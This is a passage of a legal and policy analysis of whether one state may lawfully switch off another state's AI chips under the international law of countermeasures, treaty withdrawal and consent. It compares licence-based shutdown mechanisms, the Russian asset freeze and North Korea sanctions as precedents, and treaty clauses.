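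The words "as far as possible" allow for some lasting effects. The Commission gave the example of a duty to notify another state of a planned activity. If a state withholds the notice, sending it after the activity is over is useless, but the state can still give notice of the next one. Similarly, restoring an airline's landing rights does not bring back the passengers it lost. A must be able to resume performing its duty to B, but it need not restore every benefit B lost while the chips were off.

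The Commission's commentary weighs against using this distinction to justify destroying chips. A's lawyers might argue that if A's duty is not to interfere with machines on B's territory, A could burn out 20,000 chips and then resume performing the duty by leaving B's other machines alone. But under the commentary, countermeasures should not create situations that nobody can rectify whatever the responsible state does next, and irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Destroying the chips also gives A no leverage, because B cannot get them back by complying.

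The phrase "as far as possible" also does little to excuse a state whose only means of shutdown is destructive. The Commission took the phrase to mean that a state with several lawful and effective countermeasures available should pick one it can reverse. A will nearly always have another option, such as suspending a trade concession.

### What chip makers have built

Much of the technology for a reversible shutdown has yet to be built. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Built-in off-switches and remote disablement were both rated as needing more research and development, meaning that they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Counting from April 2026,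 they would be ready between late 2031 and 2034, so B has its 100,000 controllable chips slightly earlier than the estimate implies.

Some of the necessary technology already exists. Nvidia's H100 can check that its built-in software carries a valid signature and report on its own state to an outside verifier. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool verifies the identity and location of data-centre chips. It covers more than 100,000 of them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

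American legislation is still mainly about finding chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by Eastland, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans a stricter bill for 2027. That bill would require an advanced chip to verify its operating licence before going online, which is much closer to the power A has in the scenario.

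### Five ways to stop a chip

Most designs rely on a licence that expires rather than a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a chip's owner can block a stop signal, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip, but cannot forge a new licence.

The table lists five methods, starting with the easiest to reverse.

| Method | What restores service | What B loses meanwhile | What can go wrong |
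|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | A new licence or a higher speed limit | Most computing power, though light work continues | Urgent services become too slow to use |
| Withholding a renewable licence | A new licence | All work on the affected chips | A broken connection or lost key keeps the chips off |
| Firmware lock, with A keeping the key | A signed unlocking message | All work on the affected chips | A faulty update stops chips from starting |
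| Erasing the keys | Nothing, unless a backup key survives | The chips themselves | A cannot correct a mistake |
| Permanent hardware disablement | New chips | The chips themselves | A cannot correct a mistake |

**Throttling.** Ansari describes a scheme, set out in a RAND report, in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a comparable product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. At 1 per cent, a 10^25 FLOP run on 20,000 chips would take almost four years instead of 14.5 days, so throttling would in practice stop the run. Small tasks could still finish, but a hospital system that normally reads a scan in ten seconds would need about 17 minutes, so A would still have to exempt urgent services.

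*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a chip that could be disabled by withholding a licence, though nobody has yet built one. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits, each controlling something essential, such as addition or the routing of data. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever grants permission. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and tops up an allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops working.

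A would end this kind of shutdown by signing licences again. At 1,000 circuits per chip, a figure Petrie uses in one calculation, 20,000 chips would need 20 million licences. If A could sign 10,000 a second, it would finish in a little over half an hour. Restarting could take much longer if A had to deliver the licences by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar computing budget for each chip, would let people as well as machines handle renewals.

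Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a network failure does not stop the chips. But B could complete a 10^25 FLOP run on all 100,000 chips in 2.9 days, so a three-day licence issued just before the run would let B finish it. Shorter licences would let A stop the run sooner but would make accidental shutdowns more likely.

**Locking the firmware.** Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed adding a licence check to it within a year, ideally by updating chips that customers already owned. Chips could store spare licences to avoid needless interruptions, but B could then keep using its chips until those licences ran out. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), firmware licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand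 a state's attempts to bypass them. That makes the lock less effective for A but no harder to reverse. A faulty update could permanently damage the chips, so A should test locking and unlocking on a few identical chips of its own before locking B's.

Petrie lists destroying every signing key as an attack on the system, because it would permanently disable the chips. In the main design, the manufacturer hardwires the matching public key into each circuit, so A could not replace a lost signing key with a new one. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A could leave one with a neutral state, so that a fire or a change of government in A would not make a temporary shutdown permanent.

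Some proposed chips would contain microscopic fuses that blow if someone tampers with them, disabling the hardware. B's engineers could blow these fuses while trying to get round a temporary shutdown. A would blame the engineers, but B would have a fair complaint if A knew about the fuses and had not mentioned them. A should therefore warn B about them in its notice.

Only the first three methods fit Article 49(3), and even they cause losses that A cannot reverse. Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model from which training can resume. If B saves one every hour, a sudden halt on 20,000 chips destroys at most 20,000 chip-hours of work, or about 0.3 per cent of the run. If B has saved none, it loses the whole run. A short warning would let B save its work, but in Case 3 it would also let B hide a copy of a model it had no right to train. Checkpoints do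 not help customer services, where requests go unanswered while the chips are off.

### The permanent kill switch in the MIRI draft's notes

In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China "permanently shut off" each other's chip clusters.

A permanent shutdown would probably fail as a countermeasure, because countermeasures are limited to non-performance "for the time being" and A could have put at least as much pressure on B with a lock it could later open. The mismatch is especially plain in Case 2, where B owes the deletion of one model and some money, but A would have destroyed chips that B could have used lawfully for years.

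The switch might still be a good deterrent. A state that knows its rival can destroy its clusters may decide not to leave the treaty, or not to train a forbidden system after leaving. But the switch stops deterring once A uses it, because B then has no clusters left to protect and may retaliate against A's. Destruction triggered by a false alarm or a stolen key would be just as irreversible. Governments that want this deterrent should write it into a survival clause and not expect Article 49 to excuse its use.

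### Licences that several states must sign

The other device that Scher and colleagues mention, a lock that needs regular approval from several states, is easier to defend as a countermeasure. States that stop approving a chip's licence can start approving it again.

The voting rule determines who can stop the chips and who can restart them. Suppose five states hold keys. If all five must sign for B's chips to run, A can stop them by refusing, but any other state can also keep them off after A is satisfied. If any three signatures are enough, no single state can stop the chips or prevent a restart. This makes the shutdown easier to reverse and protects B better against abuse, but A would have to persuade at least two other states to refuse with it. Each of them would need its own legal justification, and in Case 4 a state whose hospitals were unharmed might not have one.

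Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how the system should treat a state that fails to answer. If silence counts as refusal, a government in the middle of a crisis could keep B's chips off without deciding to. If it counts as approval, a state could lose its veto because of a network fault.

Governments might still be more willing to accept shared control. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would give whoever holds the switch more leverage than many states would tolerate.

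### Freezing and confiscating Russian state assets

Governments are having a similar argument about the Russian state assets they froze in 2022. Most of those in the European Union are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. It had €204 billion of them in September 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*.

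The EU's freeze on Russian money, whatever its legal basis, illustrates the same limit. The EU can lift the freeze and give Russia its money back, but it could not release money that it had confiscated and Ukraine had spent.

In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite. Its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the assets would stay in Europe unless Russia fully paid for the damage it had caused in Ukraine, according to Avaz's *Kalas*. An indefinite freeze can still be legally temporary, because Article 49 sets no deadline and Russia can end the freeze by meeting its obligations.

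EU leaders failed that month to agree on a plan to use the assets, mainly because Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, feared the legal and financial risks. Ukraine and several EU countries revived the idea in September 2026 because they want money for Ukraine without more debt for European taxpayers. Rebuilding Ukraine may cost almost three times what Euroclear holds, so supporters can say that Europe would only be collecting part of what Russia already owes. They could add that money is replaceable, so the EU could repay the same amount if a peace settlement required it.

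Euroclear disagrees. Its managing director, Edwin De Pauw, told the European Parliament on 19 November 2026 that no proposal had adequately explained how EU countries would absorb the risks. He warned that investors might lose confidence in the protection of assets in Europe.

Russia is already retaliating against the freeze itself. In May 2026 a Moscow court upheld the Russian central bank's claim against Euroclear for 18.17 trillion roubles, about $249 billion. Euroclear's lawyers say the court violated the company's right to a fair trial, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστήριο της Μόσχας δικαίωσε την Κεντρική Τράπεζα της Ρωσίας* (2026). Russia has since put Nestlé factories and Auchan supermarkets under "temporary administration", according to UNN's *Russia demands more than 18 trillion rubles from Europe for frozen assets*.

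Under the law of countermeasures, opponents of confiscation have the better argument. A state may freeze property to press Russia to pay reparation, but that does not entitle it to take the property and treat the debt as paid. The argument that money is replaceable would be stronger if the EU had made a firm, funded promise to repay. Supporters might find another legal basis for confiscation, such as a peace treaty in which Russia consents to it.

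In late 2026 the EU was still using only the income from the Russian assets. Euroclear had handed over €8 billion of that income since July 2024, and senior officials described using the assets themselves as their least desired option, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026). The EU has reserved the right to use the assets if Russia does not pay reparations.

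Spending the income may make the freeze harder to end. Report's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026), which relies on Russian media and should be read with some caution, claims that the European Commission expects to repay about €140 billion of loans from this income. At €3 billion to €4 billion a year, that would take at least 35 years. If those figures are right, the EU would have a financial reason to keep the freeze even after Russia had complied. A could have a similar reason to prolong the shutdown if its own companies took over B's customers.

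A shutdown is in one respect harder to undo than an asset freeze, because frozen money can earn interest while idle chips earn nothing and soon become outdated.

### When the shutdown must end

Article 53 does not specify who decides whether B has complied. A judges this at its own risk, as it did when it judged that B had committed the original wrongful act. If B has complied and A continues its countermeasures because it refuses to believe so, A is in breach.

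But A does not have to accept a mere promise. In 2008 the European Communities argued before the WTO's Appellate Body that the United States and Canada should suspend trade measures they had imposed over a European ban on hormone-treated beef. The Appellate Body rejected the argument and read Article 53 as allowing countermeasures to continue until the responsible state has fully complied.

The MIRI draft has a more detailed rule for Protective Actions. A state must end such an action when any one of three things happens: the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, someone verifies that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or the acting state itself finds that the threat is over. The coalition can therefore end the action even if the acting state objects. A could also use outside certification, but it could not make the end of its countermeasures depend on whether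 the threat is over, because they must end once B has complied, even if A still feels threatened.

In Case 2, the shutdown ends when B has deleted the secret model and provided whatever other reparation it owes. The treaty's inspectors can no longer enter, so A and B would have to choose a neutral technical team and agree which sites it may visit. The team could confirm that B had erased the known copies and could question the engineers, but it could not prove that nobody had kept a hidden copy. A has to accept reasonable evidence, because if it demanded certainty, the chips would stay off forever. If a hidden copy turns up later, A can start again with a new demand and notice.

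In Case 3, B must abandon the run and give credible assurances for the rest of 2030. B is still a party, so the treaty's inspectors can certify this. They should also ask about checkpoints, because B could stop in February, keep the partly trained model and lawfully finish training it in January 2031. If B had already passed the cap, A could demand that it delete the checkpoints saved after that point. Earlier checkpoints would be lawful unless the treaty also banned starting the run.

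The cap stops binding B at the end of 2030. After that, A must restore the chips if B has made full reparation, even if B openly plans to resume the run the next day.

**Case 4.** A's hospitals will know whether the attacks have stopped, but the attacks may have stopped only because A paused the company's chips. A therefore needs evidence that B has acted, for example by closing the company's accounts and seizing its servers. B's police could supply records of these steps, and a neutral security firm could check them. A should then restore the chips, unless B refuses to make reparation for its earlier inaction and a continued shutdown would still be proportionate.

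### What A owes if it waits too long

Once B has complied, A loses its excuse, and the shutdown becomes a continuing wrongful act by A. A must restart the chips and make full reparation for the loss since B complied. The Commission wrote that a state must then end its countermeasures "forthwith". A tribunal would probably allow A the hours it needs to issue licences and restart the chips safely, but not two weeks for a debate in A's parliament.

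On the earlier assumptions about price and useful life, 20,000 chips cost B about $340,000 a day to own. A ten-day delay would therefore waste $3.4 million of what B paid for them, and B could also claim any lost business it could prove.

B would have a much weaker claim for the period before it complied. Article 27 leaves open whether a state must compensate for material loss it caused under a valid excuse, but B could have ended the shutdown earlier by doing what it owed. Chips that fail to restart are a harder question, though a tribunal might excuse a few unforeseeable failures because Article 49(3) requires reversibility only as far as possible. It would be less forgiving if A had never tested the restart.

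If A still refuses to restore the chips, B becomes the injured state and, after making a demand and giving notice, can take countermeasures against A. A government that expects delays at home should authorise the restart in the same order that authorises the shutdown, so that its engineers can act on the day the inspectors report.

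## What can be done when there is no wrongful act

In Case 1, B leaves on time and then trains a system without breaching any surviving duty, so A has no wrongful act to answer with a countermeasure. But A needs an excuse only if switching off B's chips would breach a duty. So far that breach has been an assumption of the scenario, and the assumption needs checking.

B's exit helps A by releasing it from its treaty obligations to B, since a withdrawal releases both sides under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. If the AI treaty barred members from interfering with each other's chips, B lost that protection on 1 January 2031. General international law and B's other agreements with A still protect B.

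### Whether a shutdown violates B's sovereignty

Governments accept that a state has authority over the computers on its territory, but they disagree about whether a foreign state breaks a rule merely by entering those computers without permission. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) divides governments into three camps on this question.

France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorised access is a violation, whatever its effects. Austria took a similar view of industrial espionage in a 2024 position paper. On this view, A breaches a duty to B as soon as its command enters the chips' control system, even if the command pauses the chips for only ten minutes.

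Most Western states, Japan and the *Tallinn Manual* apply a test of physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Kurosaki objects that this test does not cover the theft of model weights, because the victim's machines keep working. It would still cover a shutdown. A could argue that a pause it can reverse within an hour is not a real loss of functionality, but it could hardly argue this about 20,000 chips that stay off for weeks.

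Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. Britain relies instead on the ban on intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other may decide freely. Kurosaki explains that stealing a model does not breach this ban either, because the theft does not force a government to change any decision. A shutdown is harder to defend because B, having left the treaty, may decide for itself whether to train above the cap, and A would be disabling the chips to take that decision away.

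The three camps therefore disagree widely about espionage but much less about a shutdown. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African view, but accepts that a majority of states cannot create custom simply by outnumbering the rest. A's adviser does not have to predict how that debate will end, because a command that disables working chips on B's territory for any length of time probably breaches a duty to B under all three views. In Case 1, the law of countermeasures does not excuse that breach.

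### Letting a licence lapse

A has a better argument if B's chips stop by themselves when a licence expires. A then declines to issue the next licence, without sending a command or entering any computer in B. Even a government that objects to all unauthorised access would have trouble showing that any had occurred.

The ban on intervention may not help B either. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found no breach of the customary ban in American economic pressure that included an end to aid, a 90 per cent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota and a full trade embargo. A would say that withholding a licence is likewise a refusal to keep supplying something.

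B would object that it has already paid for the chips, whereas the United States refused to buy Nicaragua's sugar but did not make it unusable. The objection is serious, and no court has decided how it applies to a machine that depends on a foreign licence. Withholding the licence is still easier to defend than sending a command, provided A has not promised to keep issuing licences.

A should look for such a promise in its agreements with B and in the terms on which it allowed the chips to be exported. The chip maker may also have promised renewals in its contracts with B's companies. The buyers could sue the maker in a national court for breaking those contracts, but breaking a commercial contract is not in itself a breach of international law.

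If the refusal is retorsion, Articles 49 to 54 do not apply, so A need not give notice, keep the shutdown proportionate or ever restore the chips. A tribunal might therefore hesitate to call a permanent shutdown of 100,000 chips merely unfriendly. A cautious government would still give notice and exempt hospitals, because it could then plead a countermeasure in the alternative if evidence of an earlier breach emerged.

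### Ending exports, updates and support

Some responses raise fewer doubts. A could stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to B, end software updates and technical support, and refuse visas to B's engineers. It could also stop B's companies from renting computing power in A or using models hosted there.

The MIRI draft would make part of this automatic. Article VI sets a presumption against transferring AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to a state outside the agreement. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could also cut off non-members' remote access to chips and models. They expect these limits to work partly because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they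 require. China's own chip industry is a partial exception.

An export ban would not stop the run in Case 1, which takes 2.9 days on chips B already has, and it would only modestly hinder later runs of this size. Suppose each chip lasts five years and B's stock is evenly spread in age, so that B loses 20,000 chips a year. After four years of a perfect embargo, B would have 20,000 chips left and could still complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 14.5 days. The ban would do more to prevent much larger runs, because B would need new chips to attempt them.

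Japan used measures of this kind against North Korea after its nuclear test of 9 October 2006. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006), Japan announced two days later that it would close its ports to North Korean ships, refuse all North Korean imports and, in principle, bar North Korean nationals from entering. Japan acted before the Security Council, which imposed its own sanctions on 14 October. Russia's ambassador complained that unilateral sanctions did not help when the Council was working on a joint approach. A should also expect this political objection.

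Existing treaties could still forbid some of these steps. The American embargo on Nicaragua was compatible with the customary ban on intervention, but the International Court of Justice found that it breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. On the day it announced the embargo, the United States gave notice that it was ending the treaty, but the notice took a year to take effect. A could make the same mistake by cutting off trade before its withdrawal from a trade agreement with B took effect.

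If both states belong to the WTO, Article XI of its main agreement on goods prohibits most export bans between them. A would probably rely on Article XXI, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A would therefore need evidence of a real crisis with B, beyond its own statement that it felt threatened.

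Kurosaki calls retorsion lawful but often inadequate, and notes that sanctions impose costs after the event without protecting what is at risk. State A faces this difficulty in Case 1. Necessity, self-defence or Security Council authorisation might justify stopping the run itself, but each is a separate ground with its own test.

### Consent given in advance

The treaty could have given A a right to shut the chips down. Under Article 20 of the Articles, a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot complain of it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. States often give such consent, for example when they let foreign aircraft cross their airspace or foreign officials conduct an inquiry on their territory. They may consent before or during the act, but if they accept it only afterwards, they are waiving a claim.

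Article 55 offers a second route by letting states agree on special rules. The Commission's draft commentary of July 2001, published by the United Nations, explains that states may agree that a breach will have only particular consequences. An AI treaty could therefore say that any run above the cap leads to a 30-day shutdown, without the demand and notice that Article 52 normally requires. A power to disable chips that inspectors cannot verify, like the one in the MIRI draft, would rest on consent instead.

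Neither article preserves a right after State B has withdrawn, and a shutdown right that covers only members probably lapses when State B leaves. State A needs a clause that expressly covers the period after withdrawal, and the MIRI draft has one.

### Protective Actions under the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" to stop the development of superintelligence. These may include cyber operations, the seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. The party needs credible evidence of such development, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

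Under Article XV(4), a state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence indicates that it is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence. Scher and colleagues did not want a government to escape Article XII by giving a year's notice. A remote shutdown would count as a cyber operation, so on its face the clause gives A the legal basis for a shutdown that it lacks in Case 1.

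Article XV(4) applies to activities aimed at superintelligence, so A would still have to show that B's run had that aim. The size of the run would not prove it. B could again compare its run with the one behind gpt-oss-120B, since nobody regards that model as superintelligent. A would need B's research plans, or evidence that the run was one step in a larger programme. Drafters who want to cover every run above 10^24 FLOP should put that number in the clause.

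Article XII applies to both parties and non-parties, but it refers to activities "in violation of" the agreement's other articles, and a non-party has no duties under those articles to violate. The drafters presumably meant activities that would be violations if the state were a party. Article XV(4) omits the phrase, so the problem is smaller for a former party such as B than for a state that never joined.

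### Whether the clause still binds B

A's case relies first on B having signed the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, so Article XII cannot be a legal basis for acting against a state that never joined. But B accepted Article XV(4) while it was a party, and that clause deals specifically with states that have left. Article 70 of the Convention allows such a clause because it is only a default rule.

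B would reply that "remains subject to" need not mean that it consents to Protective Actions after its exit. The phrase could instead warn that the remaining parties might act, leaving general law to decide whether their actions are lawful. The drafters' notes give some support to this second reading, because they describe how a withdrawal will look "in the eyes of all parties", and B is no longer a party. Article XII(8), which forbids parties to retaliate against Protective Actions, also mentions only parties. A tribunal would probably expect clearer words before finding that a state had agreed to let others disable its machines indefinitely.

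B might also claim to have withdrawn its consent. In the *Armed Activities* case of 2005, the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could end its consent to Ugandan troops on its territory at any time, without formalities. But the Court found that this consent predated the two states' written protocol and did not depend on it. Consent is harder to withdraw if B gave it in a treaty clause meant to outlast its membership, because the clause would have no effect if B could cancel that consent by letter.

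The more fundamental objection to force is that states cannot use special rules to override certain kinds of general law, as the International Law Commission concluded. The ban on aggression is a standard example. Article XII invokes self-defence to avoid a conflict with general law, but adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. The parties cannot widen the right of self-defence against other states by agreement among themselves. A government may invite foreign forces in, but B's present government would be objecting to an attack that its predecessor approved years earlier.

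If Article XII conflicts with the ban on the use of force, the whole treaty could be void. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded, and under Article 44(5) the parties cannot save the rest by removing the offending clause. A tribunal would try to read Article XII as covering only lawful force, but it would be safer to leave military action out and put remote shutdown in a separate article.

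If B was reluctant to join and did so because Article XII authorised attacks on states outside the agreement, it could also argue that the other parties obtained its consent by threatening force. Consent obtained that way is invalid under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, but B would have to prove that the threat made it join. Economic pressure, which Scher and colleagues also expect the coalition to use on hesitant states, would not normally be enough.

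### The sanctions on North Korea

Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718 as a precedent for Article XV(4). The Council adopted it unanimously five days after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods, froze assets connected with the weapons programme and barred people involved in the programme from travelling. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT more than three years earlier.

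The Security Council found a "clear threat to international peace and security" (Nautilus Institute, *Full text of United Nations Security Council measure 1718*) and acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which binds UN members whether or not they belong to the NPT. The resolution therefore shows what the Council can do to a state that has left a treaty, but not that the remaining parties may act on their own.

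Besides punishing the test, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty, according to the American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*. The Council also decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and act in line with the obligations of NPT parties. That decision comes closest to what A wants. If the Council ordered B to respect a cap on AI training, B would have a new duty under the Charter, and a training run above the cap would be wrongful even though B had left the AI treaty.

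Joyner, writing about Iran, considered that the Security Council would exceed its authority if it ordered a state to rejoin a treaty. An order to stop a particular activity is easier to defend because it does not make the state a party to a treaty. However, A may never obtain such an order. If the United States or China left the treaty, it could veto the order in the Council.

The measures were also much milder than those Article XII permits. The Council relied on Article 41 of the Charter, which covers measures short of force, and it made exceptions for humanitarian needs. China voted in favour but opposed any use of force and disliked even the cargo inspection provision. A government that bombed a former member's data centre could not cite that vote as support. Scher and colleagues accept that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme, so the example is not much of a deterrent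 either.

### Three clauses compared

Drafters have at least three ways to give A a legal basis for acting in Case 1. Each changes B's position on 2 January 2031, when the run begins.

| Clause in the treaty | B's position when the run begins | A's basis for a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The training cap survives withdrawal | B has left, but the cap still binds it | A countermeasure against the run, within Articles 49 to 54 |
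| Withdrawal takes effect only after B surrenders its chips | B is still a party, because it kept its chips | A countermeasure against the run, or any shutdown power that members have accepted |
| A right of shutdown survives withdrawal | B has left, but its consent continues | B's consent, within the terms of the clause |

A cap that survives withdrawal fits most easily into existing law, because it makes B's run an ordinary breach. But A must then meet every condition on countermeasures, including demand and notice, and a run on all 100,000 chips takes less than three days. A could at least prepare during the notice period for withdrawal.

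Making withdrawal conditional on surrendering the chips goes further than the MIRI draft expressly does, and would prevent B from leaving with its chips. But disputes over small failures could delay withdrawal. Under the draft's threshold of 16 H100s, one forgotten cluster of 17 could keep a state in the treaty for years. The clause should name a body to certify the surrender and set a deadline for it to do so. After the deadline, the withdrawal should take effect unless the body has identified specific missing chips.

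An express right of shutdown is the fastest to use because A need not prove a breach. But it doesn't make B's training run unlawful. If B disconnected its chips from the licensing system or trained on new ones that the clause did not cover, A would still have no wrongful act to answer with countermeasures. The clause should also forbid B from tampering with the shutdown mechanism. If B tampered with it after withdrawing, B would breach a duty that still bound it.

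A treaty could keep both its cap on training runs and a right to shut down chips in force after a state withdraws. For example, for five years after withdrawal, any party could suspend chips that the departing state held on its last day in the treaty, if there was credible evidence that it was using them for a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Each suspension could last up to 14 days and would exempt hospitals and emergency services, and an independent tribunal would review it within a week. The tribunal could see exactly what B had agreed to, and A could stop the run while the two governments were still disputing it.

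Governments may refuse such terms, since no state can be sure it won't be the one to leave. A would have to accept that B could use the same clause to switch off A's chips.
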